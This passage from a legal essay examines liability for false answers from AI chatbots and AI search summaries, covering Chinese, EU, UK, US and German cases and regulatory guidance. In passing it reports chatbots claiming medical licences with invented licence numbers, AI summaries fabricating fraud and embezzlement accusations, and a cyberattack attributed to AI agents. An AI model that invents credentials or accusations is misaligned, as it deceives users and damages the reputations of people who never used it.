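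The losses Liang alleged were also purely economic: a missed chance to apply to the college, and the cost of checking the information and pursuing the claim. The court therefore held that causing them would be unlawful only if the company had breached a duty of care.

Under that duty, the court said, a provider is strictly required to screen out content that the law prohibits. It must also tell users that answers may be wrong, which the company had done prominently. For accuracy, it must use the industry's standard technical measures and keep its system about as reliable as the market average. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in comments printed with the newspaper report that a provider whose system generates prohibited content is at fault because of that result, but for accuracy it only has to make a proper effort.

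As evidence of that effort, the company showed that it used retrieval and several layers of safeguards, and that its model had passed the required national security assessments. But the Hangzhou standard is rather generous, because a provider can meet it by doing what its competitors do, even if the whole industry is careless. The court said it would demand more in fields such as health care and psychological counselling.

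Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless, because there was no evidence of a missed application or extra cost, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. Liang had spotted the error during the conversation. Lawyers interviewed for a later Xinhua report in 浙江法治报 (2026) thought the case unusual for this reason, and because the app was general-purpose rather than specialised. Xiao Wan, a judge who heads one of the court's divisions, told Xinhua that inaccurate information from an AI system is not unlawful in itself and that a court has to examine whether the developer was at fault.

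On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, describes them as guidance on applying existing law, with considerable practical authority. Claimants in AI cases generally have to prove fault unless a statute says otherwise, and courts should consider how well each party could foresee and control the risk. AI systems bear no responsibility themselves, but a company is not excused merely because AI generated the harmful content. Zhao mentions no rule on chatbots' promises.

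Under these rules, a Chinese passenger in Moffatt's position would have a better case than Liang did. The passenger could show a real loss from buying tickets at full price, and the airline could easily have foreseen questions about its own fares. The passenger would still have to prove that the airline had been careless, so an airline with good testing records might win.

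## Consumer protection claims and regulators

Liang lost in Hangzhou because there was no proof of fault or loss. Under consumer protection law in many countries, a court can order a company to stop misleading consumers without proof of either, and a regulator or consumer association can bring the case, as Verbraucherzentrale NRW did in Hamm. This suits chatbot errors that cost each customer very little. If a gym's chatbot misstates the notice period for cancelling and 3,000 members each pay an extra £15, the gym receives £45,000 it should not have, but hardly any of them will sue over £15.

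In 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that one false answer to one customer can be a misleading commercial practice. A Hungarian customer of the cable company UPC had asked which period his last invoice covered, and UPC gave him the wrong end date, a mistake a chatbot could easily make. He cancelled his service as of that date to avoid paying two providers at once, and UPC later billed him for a few more days. The court found it irrelevant that UPC had made an honest mistake or that the customer could have found the right date himself. Air Canada's argument about the linked page would probably have failed under this rule, with no need to consider whether the airline had been careless.

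### The tests in four legal systems

| Law | When a statement breaks it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) | It is false or likely to deceive the average consumer, and likely to change a decision about a transaction | Public authorities, competitors or consumer associations, depending on the country |
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
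| Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law | It is misleading or deceptive, or likely to be | The regulator or anyone else |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | It is false or misleading, and likely to change the average consumer's decision about a transaction | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and other public enforcers |

The average consumer in the EU and UK tests is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A "decision about a transaction" includes using a right under an existing contract, so the law covered the UPC customer's cancellation.

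None of the four tests requires intent or carelessness. The EU directive expressly allows courts to order a company to stop a practice without proof of either. In a 2013 case, Team4 Travel, an Austrian agency that sold skiing holidays to British school groups, had advertised certain hotels as exclusive to it on certain dates. The hotels had promised this in their contracts but then let a competitor book rooms too, without Team4's knowledge. The Court of Justice held that a misleading statement breaks the directive even if the trader has met the standard of professional care. A deployer whose supplier promised an accurate chatbot is in much the same position as Team4.

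American state consumer protection laws vary more. Utah's law requires knowledge or intent for some deceptive practices, so a claimant there may have to prove more than a claimant in Germany would.

Australian law also helps consumers challenge promises, which is harder to do through a negligent misrepresentation claim in California. Under section 4 of the Australian Consumer Law, a statement about the future is misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for making it, and the company has to produce evidence of those grounds. If a shop's chatbot writes "we will refund you $380" and the shop never refunds such purchases, the shop would probably struggle to produce that evidence.

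A company that only passes on someone else's statement has a better defence. In *Google v ACCC* (2013), Australia's High Court held that Google had not itself misled anyone by displaying misleading advertisements, because reasonable users would understand that the advertisers had written them. The ruling does little to help a shop whose chatbot describes the shop's refund policy, because users have no advertiser to attribute the answer to.

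Customers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, but they can sue under many state consumer laws. Section 5 also excludes banks and airlines. Financial regulators oversee bank chatbots, and a passenger misled by a US airline's chatbot could complain to the Department of Transportation, which has a similar power over airlines.

In the UK, a misled customer's right to redress is separate from the regulator's powers. When the 2024 Act's rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025, the government kept the 2008 rules on individual redress in force until it made new ones. Under those rules, a customer can claim a discount of 25%, 50%, 75% or the whole price, depending on how serious the practice was, and damages for further losses.

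The separate-entity defence may still help a company against a claim for damages. Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells a guest that a £400 stay includes the pool, which is closed for repairs. She books because of this, then spends £30 on tickets to a public pool. If the false answer was more than minor, she can claim at least £100 off the price, however careful the hotel was. But the hotel can avoid paying the £30 if it proves that the false answer resulted from a mistake, someone else's fault or something beyond its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions. A supplier's failure, or even the unpredictability of a language model, could be relevant to that defence, but would not reduce the discount.

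### False claims about an AI product

Some enforcement concerns companies' own claims about their AI systems rather than the systems' statements to users. The best-known American example is DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC charged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed like a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check its work. The agency also objected to its claim that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

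Texas reached a settlement the same month with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than one in 100,000, which the state's attorney general said was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its number and paid nothing, but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure.

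Failing to disclose a product's faults can also mislead people. Italy's competition authority opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek because it thought the company's warnings about hallucination were too hard to notice. In January 2026, the authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. It imposed no fine and did not find that DeepSeek had broken the law.

Neither American company could plausibly blame its AI, because the disputed statements were in its own advertising. These cases therefore give little guidance on who is responsible for what a chatbot says. They still matter to deployers because a clinic that bought a chatbot based on an inflated accuracy figure, for example, may have a claim against the supplier.

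### Bank chatbots

The main American document on false statements by a company's own chatbot is *Chatbots in consumer finance*, published in June 2023 by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces consumer finance law. It reported that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and that about 37% of the population had dealt with one in 2022. The CFPB wrote that chatbots must comply with federal consumer finance law "like the processes they replace", and that a company may be liable if its chatbot does not.

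In that report, the agency placed the legal duty on the financial institution, even though many banks depend on outside technology. Kasisto, for example, provided chatbots for JPMorgan Chase and TD Bank, and Wells Fargo built its assistant on Google's cloud platform. No bank was defending itself in the report, so the agency didn't have to answer the argument that a chatbot is a separate entity from the company that uses it.

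The report also covers a type of error that ordinary misrepresentation law handles badly. A bank can break the law because its chatbot fails to recognise that a customer is exercising a legal right. Under federal rules, a bank generally has ten business days to investigate after it receives notice of an unauthorised electronic payment. If a customer types that she does not recognise a $240 debit and the chatbot replies with her account balance, the reply contains nothing false, but she can argue that her message notified the bank and started the ten-day period.

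In one complaint in the report, a customer said that a bank's chat service had promised to open a dispute and pay a temporary credit within 48 hours. Nobody opened the dispute. A second agent repeated the promise, but two days later the dispute had still not appeared. The complaint does not make clear whether the "agents" were people or software, but the bank's duty to handle disputes should be the same either way.

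The report is weak authority, however. According to a note at the end, it creates no obligations and is not an official interpretation of any statute or regulation. The agency also named no bank that had broken the law through a chatbot's false answer and announced no penalty for such an answer.

### Chatbots that claim a medical licence

DLA Piper considers cases about unlicensed medical or legal practice the closest American equivalents to the Hamm judgment. The most prominent is Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. The state filed it in the Commonwealth Court on 1 May 2026, and no ruling was publicly known by December. It was Pennsylvania's first suit against a chatbot's owner over medical content, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*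 (2026).

The allegations in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) rest on one investigator's conversation. He searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as a doctor of psychiatry with the user as its patient. When he wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time, Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess if medication might help, and Emilie said this was within its remit as a doctor. It then claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

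Pennsylvania sued under its Medical Practice Act, a licensing law. As with a consumer protection claim, the state can ask for an order to stop the unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was injured. This helps the state because the only conversation described in detail was between the chatbot and an investigator, who was in no danger of relying on what it said.

It is harder to decide whose conduct this was, because nobody at Character Technologies claimed to be a psychiatrist. The state argues that the company practises medicine "by allowing" a character to talk to the public while posing as a licensed doctor. This sounds more like a failure to supervise than a false statement by the company itself, and it resembles the lighter responsibility that Aesthetify wanted. A court might accept the argument, but the state's case would be stronger if it also argued that the company's own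 model had generated the licence number.

Character Technologies can more plausibly distance itself from its chatbot's claims than Aesthetify could. Users have created more than 18 million characters on the site, and the petition does not identify Emilie's creator. If a user wrote the description, the company can argue that someone else presented the chatbot as a doctor. It could then invoke the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. That argument is much stronger for the description than for the licence number, which no user is said to have supplied. No reply from the company has come to light, so it is unclear whether it will make either argument.

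It may also say that its characters are obviously fictional. Tests by the news organisation Spotlight PA suggest that the strength of that argument depends on how the conversation began. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. On one of them, Replika, the chatbot first said it could not give medical advice and recommended seeing a health-care provider. It invented a number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who does that has created the fiction and is unlikely to be misled by it, much like Chris Bakke with his one-dollar Tahoe. Someone who searches for help with depression and finds a ready-made psychiatrist is more likely to be misled. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test, so the false claims don't seem to be unavoidable with language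 models.

California has dealt with part of the attribution problem by statute. Since January 2026, its licensing boards have been able to act against a company that develops or deploys an AI system if the system's wording falsely implies that it has a health-care licence. This avoids the question of whether a chatbot "practises" medicine. Other states have gone further. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada.

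State officials generally accept AI as an aid to licensed professionals in medicine or law and concentrate on products sold as replacements for them, according to a law-firm analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). A clinic's chatbot that answers questions about appointments is therefore an unlikely target, unless it starts diagnosing patients or inventing qualifications for the staff.

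### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate consumer protection lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. The claims concern both what the company said about its product and what the chatbot told users. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office accuses the company of deception about ChatGPT's safety. Iowa also objects to the chatbot's answers, including dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

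Iowa may not have to prove that each bad answer was OpenAI's own statement. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that the state accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions. On that theory, the unlawful conduct is this failure, and the false answers are evidence that ChatGPT was riskier than users had reason to think. But OpenAI would have more to dispute, because a court would have to examine its disclosures and safeguards.

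OpenAI did not publicly blame ChatGPT. In its press statement, it pointed to safeguards for teenagers, break reminders and outside experts who review the model's behaviour. The company in effect argued that it had been careful, and so accepted that the system was its responsibility. The statement does not limit what its lawyers can argue later, and no court had ruled on the claims by early December.

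In November 2026, the California Attorney General filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents. In it, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" systems acting on their own and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

### The UK's guidance for businesses

In guidance published in March 2026, the CMA said that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee. This rejects the separate-entity defence, which no company is yet known to have tried in a British consumer case. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the guidance is not legally binding. But the CMA can now decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on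 consumers* (2026) confirms that the CMA considers that these powers apply to AI agents as they do to people.

The comparison with employees is useful but inexact, because the 2024 Act covers people who act in a trader's name or on its behalf, and a chatbot is not a person. A British court could reach the CMA's result more simply by treating the chatbot's answers as the trader's own conduct, as the Hamm judges did.

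The CMA tells businesses to test their AI agents before launch, have someone with suitable experience review conversations regularly, and act quickly if something goes wrong. In one of its examples, a refund agent sometimes ignores the company's extended returns policy, so customers lose a contractual right. The CMA suggests refining the prompts and workflows to fix this.

A company that follows all this advice can still break the law, because a false answer about a returns period is misleading whether or not anyone reviews the chatbot's conversations. Careful supervision does make a fine less likely, though. The CMA's powers are aimed at practices that harm consumers collectively, and its examples involve agents that "keep" giving wrong information or do so inconsistently across many customers. The CMA is unlikely to act on an isolated error that the company corrects the same day, but the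 customer who received the wrong answer may still have a claim of her own.

No CMA fine over a chatbot's false answer had come to light by December 2026.

### What enforcement leaves out

Customers often receive little or nothing from these cases. Aesthetify's patients received no money, because Verbraucherzentrale NRW had not asked for any on their behalf. The Texas settlement involved no payment. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court made refunds harder to obtain by holding that the FTC could not recover customers' money through its main power to sue. The FTC has other routes, but they are slower or cover fewer cases. A settlement such as DoNotPay's avoids the problem because the company agrees to pay.

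A regulator's order can change how a company behaves even if it compensates no one. If DoNotPay breaks its order, it faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, which it did not face for its original advertising. But someone who has already lost money because of a false answer usually needs to bring a private claim as well.

Settlements also set little precedent. DoNotPay and Pieces made no admission, and no judge decided whether either had misled anyone. The settlements therefore do not show deployers how a court would treat a chatbot's invented answer, and customers cannot rely on them as proof in a separate lawsuit. The Hamm judgment is more useful, partly because Aesthetify refused to sign the association's undertaking, so the judges had to give reasons.

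Federal priorities have changed since the best-known American documents appeared. In April 2025, the CFPB's chief legal officer told staff to halve the number of examinations and focus on fraud with identifiable victims. The agency also now labels its press release about bank chatbots as archived and possibly outdated, though the label alone does not show a change of policy. The FTC, under new leadership, finalised the DoNotPay order in February 2025, but in December it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. The statutes did not change, so a later administration could enforce them more actively.

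States have filed the most prominent cases of 2026, but an order in any of them would bind only the company named. If Pennsylvania wins its case against Character Technologies, the order will not apply to the five other services whose chatbots gave Spotlight PA false licence numbers. The state would have to sue each of them separately or hope that they change their chatbots to avoid a lawsuit.

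## AI search summaries and defamation of other people

A false AI answer can also harm someone who never used the system. If a search engine's AI summary says that a local roofer cheats pensioners, the roofer may lose the reader's business, while the reader loses very little. The roofer has no contract with the search company and did not rely on the summary, so claims like Moffatt's and Liang's do not help. The roofer has to sue over the damage to their reputation. Common-law countries call this claim defamation. German courts treat it as a violation of personality rights, which both people and companies have.

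The defence is different too, because a search engine does collect what other people have published, while Air Canada could hardly say that somebody else had written its refund policy. The EU and the United States both limit the liability of online services for content supplied by others, through rules known as intermediary privileges. Legislators designed these rules with web hosts and forums in mind, and courts now have to decide whether they cover a summary that a language model writes from search results.

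### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested adding. Google's AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, began with "yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It linked the publishing house and a subsidiary to other companies that it associated with subscription traps. It also accused them of often changing names and web addresses to avoid being traced, and told readers what to do. A second search six days later produced similar accusations and a new one, that the publishing house billed people for services after phone calls that had never happened.

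LG München I, a regional court in Munich, found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies. The overview's first source, a law firm's warning about different businesses, did not mention the publishers. The court did not establish how the mistake arose, but it may have been the same kind of mix-up as in Aesthetify's case.

The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed, and one version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

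On 28 May 2026, the court granted an interim injunction (26 O 869/26). In this fast procedure, claimants must make their facts credible, for example with a sworn statement, but don't have to prove them fully. Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000.

### Why the overview counted as Google's own statement

The case depended on whether Google was a direct or an indirect interferer, a distinction German courts still use for personality rights. Google said it was at most an indirect interferer, because it only displayed other people's information automatically. It would then have had to act only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation.

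The court began with a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice on ordinary search results (VI ZR 489/16). Under that decision, an operator that makes other people's pages findable is a direct interferer only if it adopts their content as its own. The test is whether a reasonable average user would think the operator had visibly taken responsibility for the content. The Federal Court had told lower courts to be cautious about finding that an operator had adopted content in this way.

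The Munich court nevertheless found that the overview was Google's own statement. It pointed out that the overview answered the search with a "yes", sorted the accusations under its own headings and ended with advice, none of which came from the linked pages in that form. Google had also chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. But the court's main reason was that the overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made.

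The last reason is by far the strongest. If nobody else has said that a publisher works with fraudsters, Google cannot be passing the claim on. The point about wording is weaker, since a librarian who sums up a book uses her own words without vouching for its claims. The point about influence resembles the Hamm control test, but it would also apply to ordinary links, because Google controls the algorithm that ranks them, and the court accepted that those links deserve more protection.

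In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the court's theory of liability unusual. The theory is new for search engines, but it is less unusual when compared with the Hamm judgment two weeks earlier, in which the court treated a chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct.

### Why the search and autocomplete cases did not help Google

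In 2018, the Federal Court gave two main reasons for protecting search engines. People cannot use the internet sensibly without them, and an operator usually cannot find out whether an accusation is true because it has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. The Munich court thought neither reason fitted the overviews. Users can still find their way with ordinary links, and Google could have discovered this error without contacting anyone, by comparing its summary with the pages it cited.

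Google also relied on the 2013 autocomplete decision, which Aesthetify had used. There the Federal Court held that Google was responsible in principle for its search suggestions, but generally had to check them only after it learned of a possible violation. The Munich court replied that an overview answers a question rather than suggesting one, as autocomplete does.

The court then considered what would happen if Google had to act only on obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because its article said nothing about them. Google would not have to act either, because it is not obvious to an outsider whether two companies are connected. Google had itself said in its defence that it did not know whether the publishers had links to the other businesses. Nobody would then be answerable for the false claim, which the court regarded as a further reason not to apply the older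 cases.

This argument works only for statements the AI invented. If an overview accurately repeats a lie from a blog, the victim can sue the blogger. Yet the injunction also covers accusations that may have had some basis in online reviews, such as ignoring letters and failing to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. The court held that Google had adopted these claims by rewording them, and that anonymous reviews did not show they were true. A higher court could easily uphold the ban on the invented connection but be more hesitant about the other accusations.

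The court did not decide whether Google had to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google had not compared the text with its sources. Google might therefore lose even if a higher court decided that a search company may wait for a complaint before checking, as long as its duty after a complaint covered more than obvious violations.

### What the EU privilege protects

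Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for its users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. The Munich court refused to apply this protection because Google had done more than store what others had written.

Even if the privilege had applied, it would have helped Google little. As the court noted, the Act still allows national courts to order a service to stop an infringement. The privilege matters more for damages, which the publishers did not seek here. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* says the court's arguments "dismantle the liability shield" that Google has had in Germany since the early 2000s. That is too strong for a first-instance ruling that does not affect ordinary search results.

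The court also considered freedom of expression. It classed the statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, and German law protects opinions generously, even harsh ones given without reasons. But the court gave this opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it, it expressed nobody's conviction, and it rested on a false factual claim. Google therefore had to answer for the overview as its own statement, without the full protection given to a person who believes what they say. These two conclusions are compatible because a company can be responsible for a statement that nobody in the company believes.

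The publishing house won on eight of the ten statements it challenged. It lost on the claim that it worked with a particular debt-collection firm, because using debt collectors is not disreputable in itself and the publishers did not show that the claim was false. It also lost on an accusation that did not appear in either overview, though a reader might have inferred it.

### The perfume case in Berlin

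Four days later, on 1 June 2026, LG Berlin II, a regional court in Berlin, rejected an application for an interim injunction over the same product (52 O 62/26 eV). The applicant, part of a perfume group, objected to answers about "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate famous ones. When a user asked for scent twins of a particular brand, AI Overviews and the conversational AI Mode listed imitations and linked to their sellers. Advertisements for imitations sometimes appeared above the overview.

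The applicant said Google was infringing its trade marks. Under EU law, a company infringes a mark only if it "uses" the mark itself, which requires active conduct and control over the use. It must also use the mark in its own commercial communication, meaning communication that promotes its business. In 2010, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Google did not use a trade mark by letting advertisers select it as a keyword, even though they paid Google for this. In a 2022 case between Louboutin and Amazon, the court said that an online marketplace may itself be using a mark if shoppers could think the marketplace is selling the goods.

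The Berlin court found no use. It held that a reasonably attentive user recognises the AI texts as a new format for search results and does not think Google is connected with the perfumes. It also found that Google had no determining influence on the content, which depended on what other people had published and how well it matched the question. There was no sign that Google's AI favoured its advertisers' pages.

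The applicant's claim under unfair competition law failed for a different reason. The court did not regard the applicant and Google as competitors, because the applicant sells perfume and Google runs a search engine. Any boost to sales of the imitations was only a side effect.

### How far the two courts disagree

| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Main legal question | Did Google violate the publishers' personality rights? | Did Google use the perfume brands as trade marks? |
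| Did the linked pages support the text? | No, not for the connection with the other companies | Yes, they compared the brands with imitations |
| Complaint to Google | Made, and the court took it into account | Made, but the applicant did not argue that Google had wrongly failed to act |
| How users understand the text | As a self-contained answer that Google has formulated | As a summary of other people's content |
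| Google's influence on the text | Only Google can influence the algorithms | Google has no determining influence |

The results are compatible because an AI Overview could be Google's own statement without being a use of every brand it mentions. A magazine that prints a list of cheap alternatives to famous perfumes has written the list itself, but it is not selling perfume, and the brands would usually have no trade mark claim against it. The Berlin applicant also expressly said that its case was not about what Google did after receiving notice, so another claimant could still win in Berlin by showing that Google knew of a clear infringement and did nothing.

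The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Berlin court found that Google had not used the marks, and also said that Google does not adopt the content of its AI texts as its own. It added that users would understand this even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources. The Munich court had held that Google does adopt the content as its own.

This disagreement comes partly from the different facts of the cases. The Berlin court found that the content depends on what other people have published, which makes sense for a list of perfumes found on sellers' websites but cannot be right for a fraud accusation that appears on no website. The different facts don't explain the disagreement about how users see overviews, because readers who don't check the sources can't tell which sentences the model invented. If they see the true sentences as other people's content, they presumably see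 the invented ones that way too.

The law firm SKW Schwarz, comparing the Munich judgment with another German decision, says that courts stop treating a service as a neutral intermediary if users understand the AI's output as the provider's own statement. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what users think, but neither judgment cites a survey of users, and the judges relied on their own impressions of the page.

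The Munich approach seems better for invented claims because only the search company could have prevented them. Berlin's view is at least reasonable for accurate summaries, where a duty to correct the text after a complaint may be enough.

### Grok in Hamburg, and the appeals

The Hamburg order of September 2025 raised fewer difficulties. It relied on how xAI had presented Grok's statements on the chatbot's own X account. Grok had written that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a campaigning association that in fact relies on donations.

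A reader of that account sees a post by Grok, much as they would see one by a newspaper or a politician. The company has a better argument with a search page, because the summary appears with links to the pages it draws on. The Hamburg order therefore supports Munich's result but does not show how Hamburg's judges would have decided the perfume case.

All three decisions are interim and come from courts of first instance. On 12 June 2026, Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, which it said concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court of Munich. By December, no decision from that court had come to light, nor had any appeal in the Berlin case or later ruling in the Hamburg case.

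Germany's highest civil court cannot settle the disagreement through these interim proceedings, because they cannot be appealed beyond a higher regional court. For it to rule, one of the claimants or someone else would have to bring a full lawsuit. A court could also ask the Court of Justice of the EU whether the Digital Services Act protects AI summaries, and the EU court's answer would bind every member state.

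### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

The American privilege is stronger. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A website can generally keep a user's defamatory post online even after the victim has complained, whereas a European host that did so could lose its protection.

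The privilege covers only information from someone else. The Act defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. On an ordinary reading, a company whose model composes a sentence is responsible for it at least in part. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it does not protect the output of generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the court did not decide the point.

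Some precedents favor the companies. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's preview of a legal website placed the words "indecency with a child" from one entry directly before the name of Colin O'Kroley, who appeared in the next entry and had nothing to do with that case. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only shortened and displayed another site's text. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), another appeals court held that Section 230 also protected search engines that had turned the false addresses of scam locksmiths into pins on a map, because the information behind the pins came from the scammers.

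An AI summary that faithfully shortens one web page is fairly close to these cases, but one that invents a lawsuit is not, because no one else provided the information. Jeffery Battle's case falls in between. Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because an AI summary in Bing had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. Each half of the summary may have been accurate, and O'Kroley's case also involved two true pieces of text in a misleading order. But Google's preview only placed those pieces side by side, while a sentence that attributes one man's conviction to another makes a new, false claim, so Section 230 probably should not cover it. The court did not decide this question because the judge sent Battle's case to arbitration.

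Defendants have so far shown little interest in testing whether Section 230 protects them. OpenAI did not rely on it in *Walters*, the leading American decision on AI defamation. According to Adams (2026), Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* made three arguments, none based on Section 230. Google assumed, for that motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory. The companies may think they can win more easily on other grounds, or may want to avoid an unfavourable precedent, but they have not explained the choice. No appellate ruling on whether Section 230 covers generated text had come to light by December 2026.

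Section 230's protection may also have become less valuable. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held in a social media case that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230* collects criticism of the ruling, including Masnick's argument that the law's main benefit was ending baseless cases as early as possible. An AI company might now win under Section 230 only after years of expensive litigation.

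### Walters and the problem of fault

The Munich publishers did not have to show that anyone at Google had been careless, because a German injunction of this kind does not depend on fault. American defamation law usually does require fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later decisions, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence.

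These rules rest on the assumption that a person chose the words. A claimant suing a newspaper can ask what the reporter knew and whether the editor checked the story. When a language model generates an accusation in answer to a user's question, nobody at the company has seen it, let alone doubted it. The claimant has to look for fault in what people did earlier, such as designing and releasing the model, or later, such as ignoring a complaint.

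Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, tried the first approach. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the organisation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl soon found that the answer was false and never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, a trial court in Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. She held that the answer was not defamatory in the circumstances, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings and partly because Riehl had not believed it. She also held that Walters had failed to prove fault and could not recover damages. Each ground was enough to decide the case.

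Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it had released a system it knew could make things up. Cason reasoned that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would be liable for every error however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short. OpenAI's expert said the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut that evidence.

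Actual malice was even harder for Walters to prove. He relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT could hallucinate and on its marketing of ChatGPT as a research tool. That was not enough, because nothing showed that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular answer accusing him of theft would probably be false.

Cason was right to distinguish negligence from strict liability. But comparing OpenAI with other developers has the same weakness as the Hangzhou court's use of a market average, because a developer can be as careful as its competitors and still damage many reputations.

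The damages ruling depends more on the facts. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. American courts sometimes presume damage from serious accusations, but on matters of public concern the claimant must first prove actual malice. In any case, the only person known to have read the answer had not believed it. Walters could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction.

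*Walters* therefore gives little guidance on cases where the victim's customers believed the false statement. It does not bind courts in other states. The Starbuck opinion of July 2026 cites *Walters* without mentioning any appeal.

### Wolf River v. Google

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, has evidence of its losses. It sued Google in March 2025, after customers cancelled contracts because of a government lawsuit that did not exist. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the customers had read in Google search results that the company had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

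Wolf River alleges in its complaint that Google's overview cited several sources and that none contained the accusation, much as in the Munich case. One customer ended a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had explained that the information was false. Wolf River initially put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

Wolf River also appears to be a private figure, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) points out. If so, it may only have to prove negligence to recover its actual losses. It could argue, as in the Munich case, that a careful search company would compare each accusation in a summary with the page cited for it, a check that software can at least partly automate. This would give a court the specific precaution that Walters failed to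 identify, although Google could reply that such checks also miss errors.

No court has yet considered that argument. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. A defendant generally cannot appeal such an order. The ruling decided only which court should hear the case, and no later decision was known as of December 2026.

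### Starbuck v. Google

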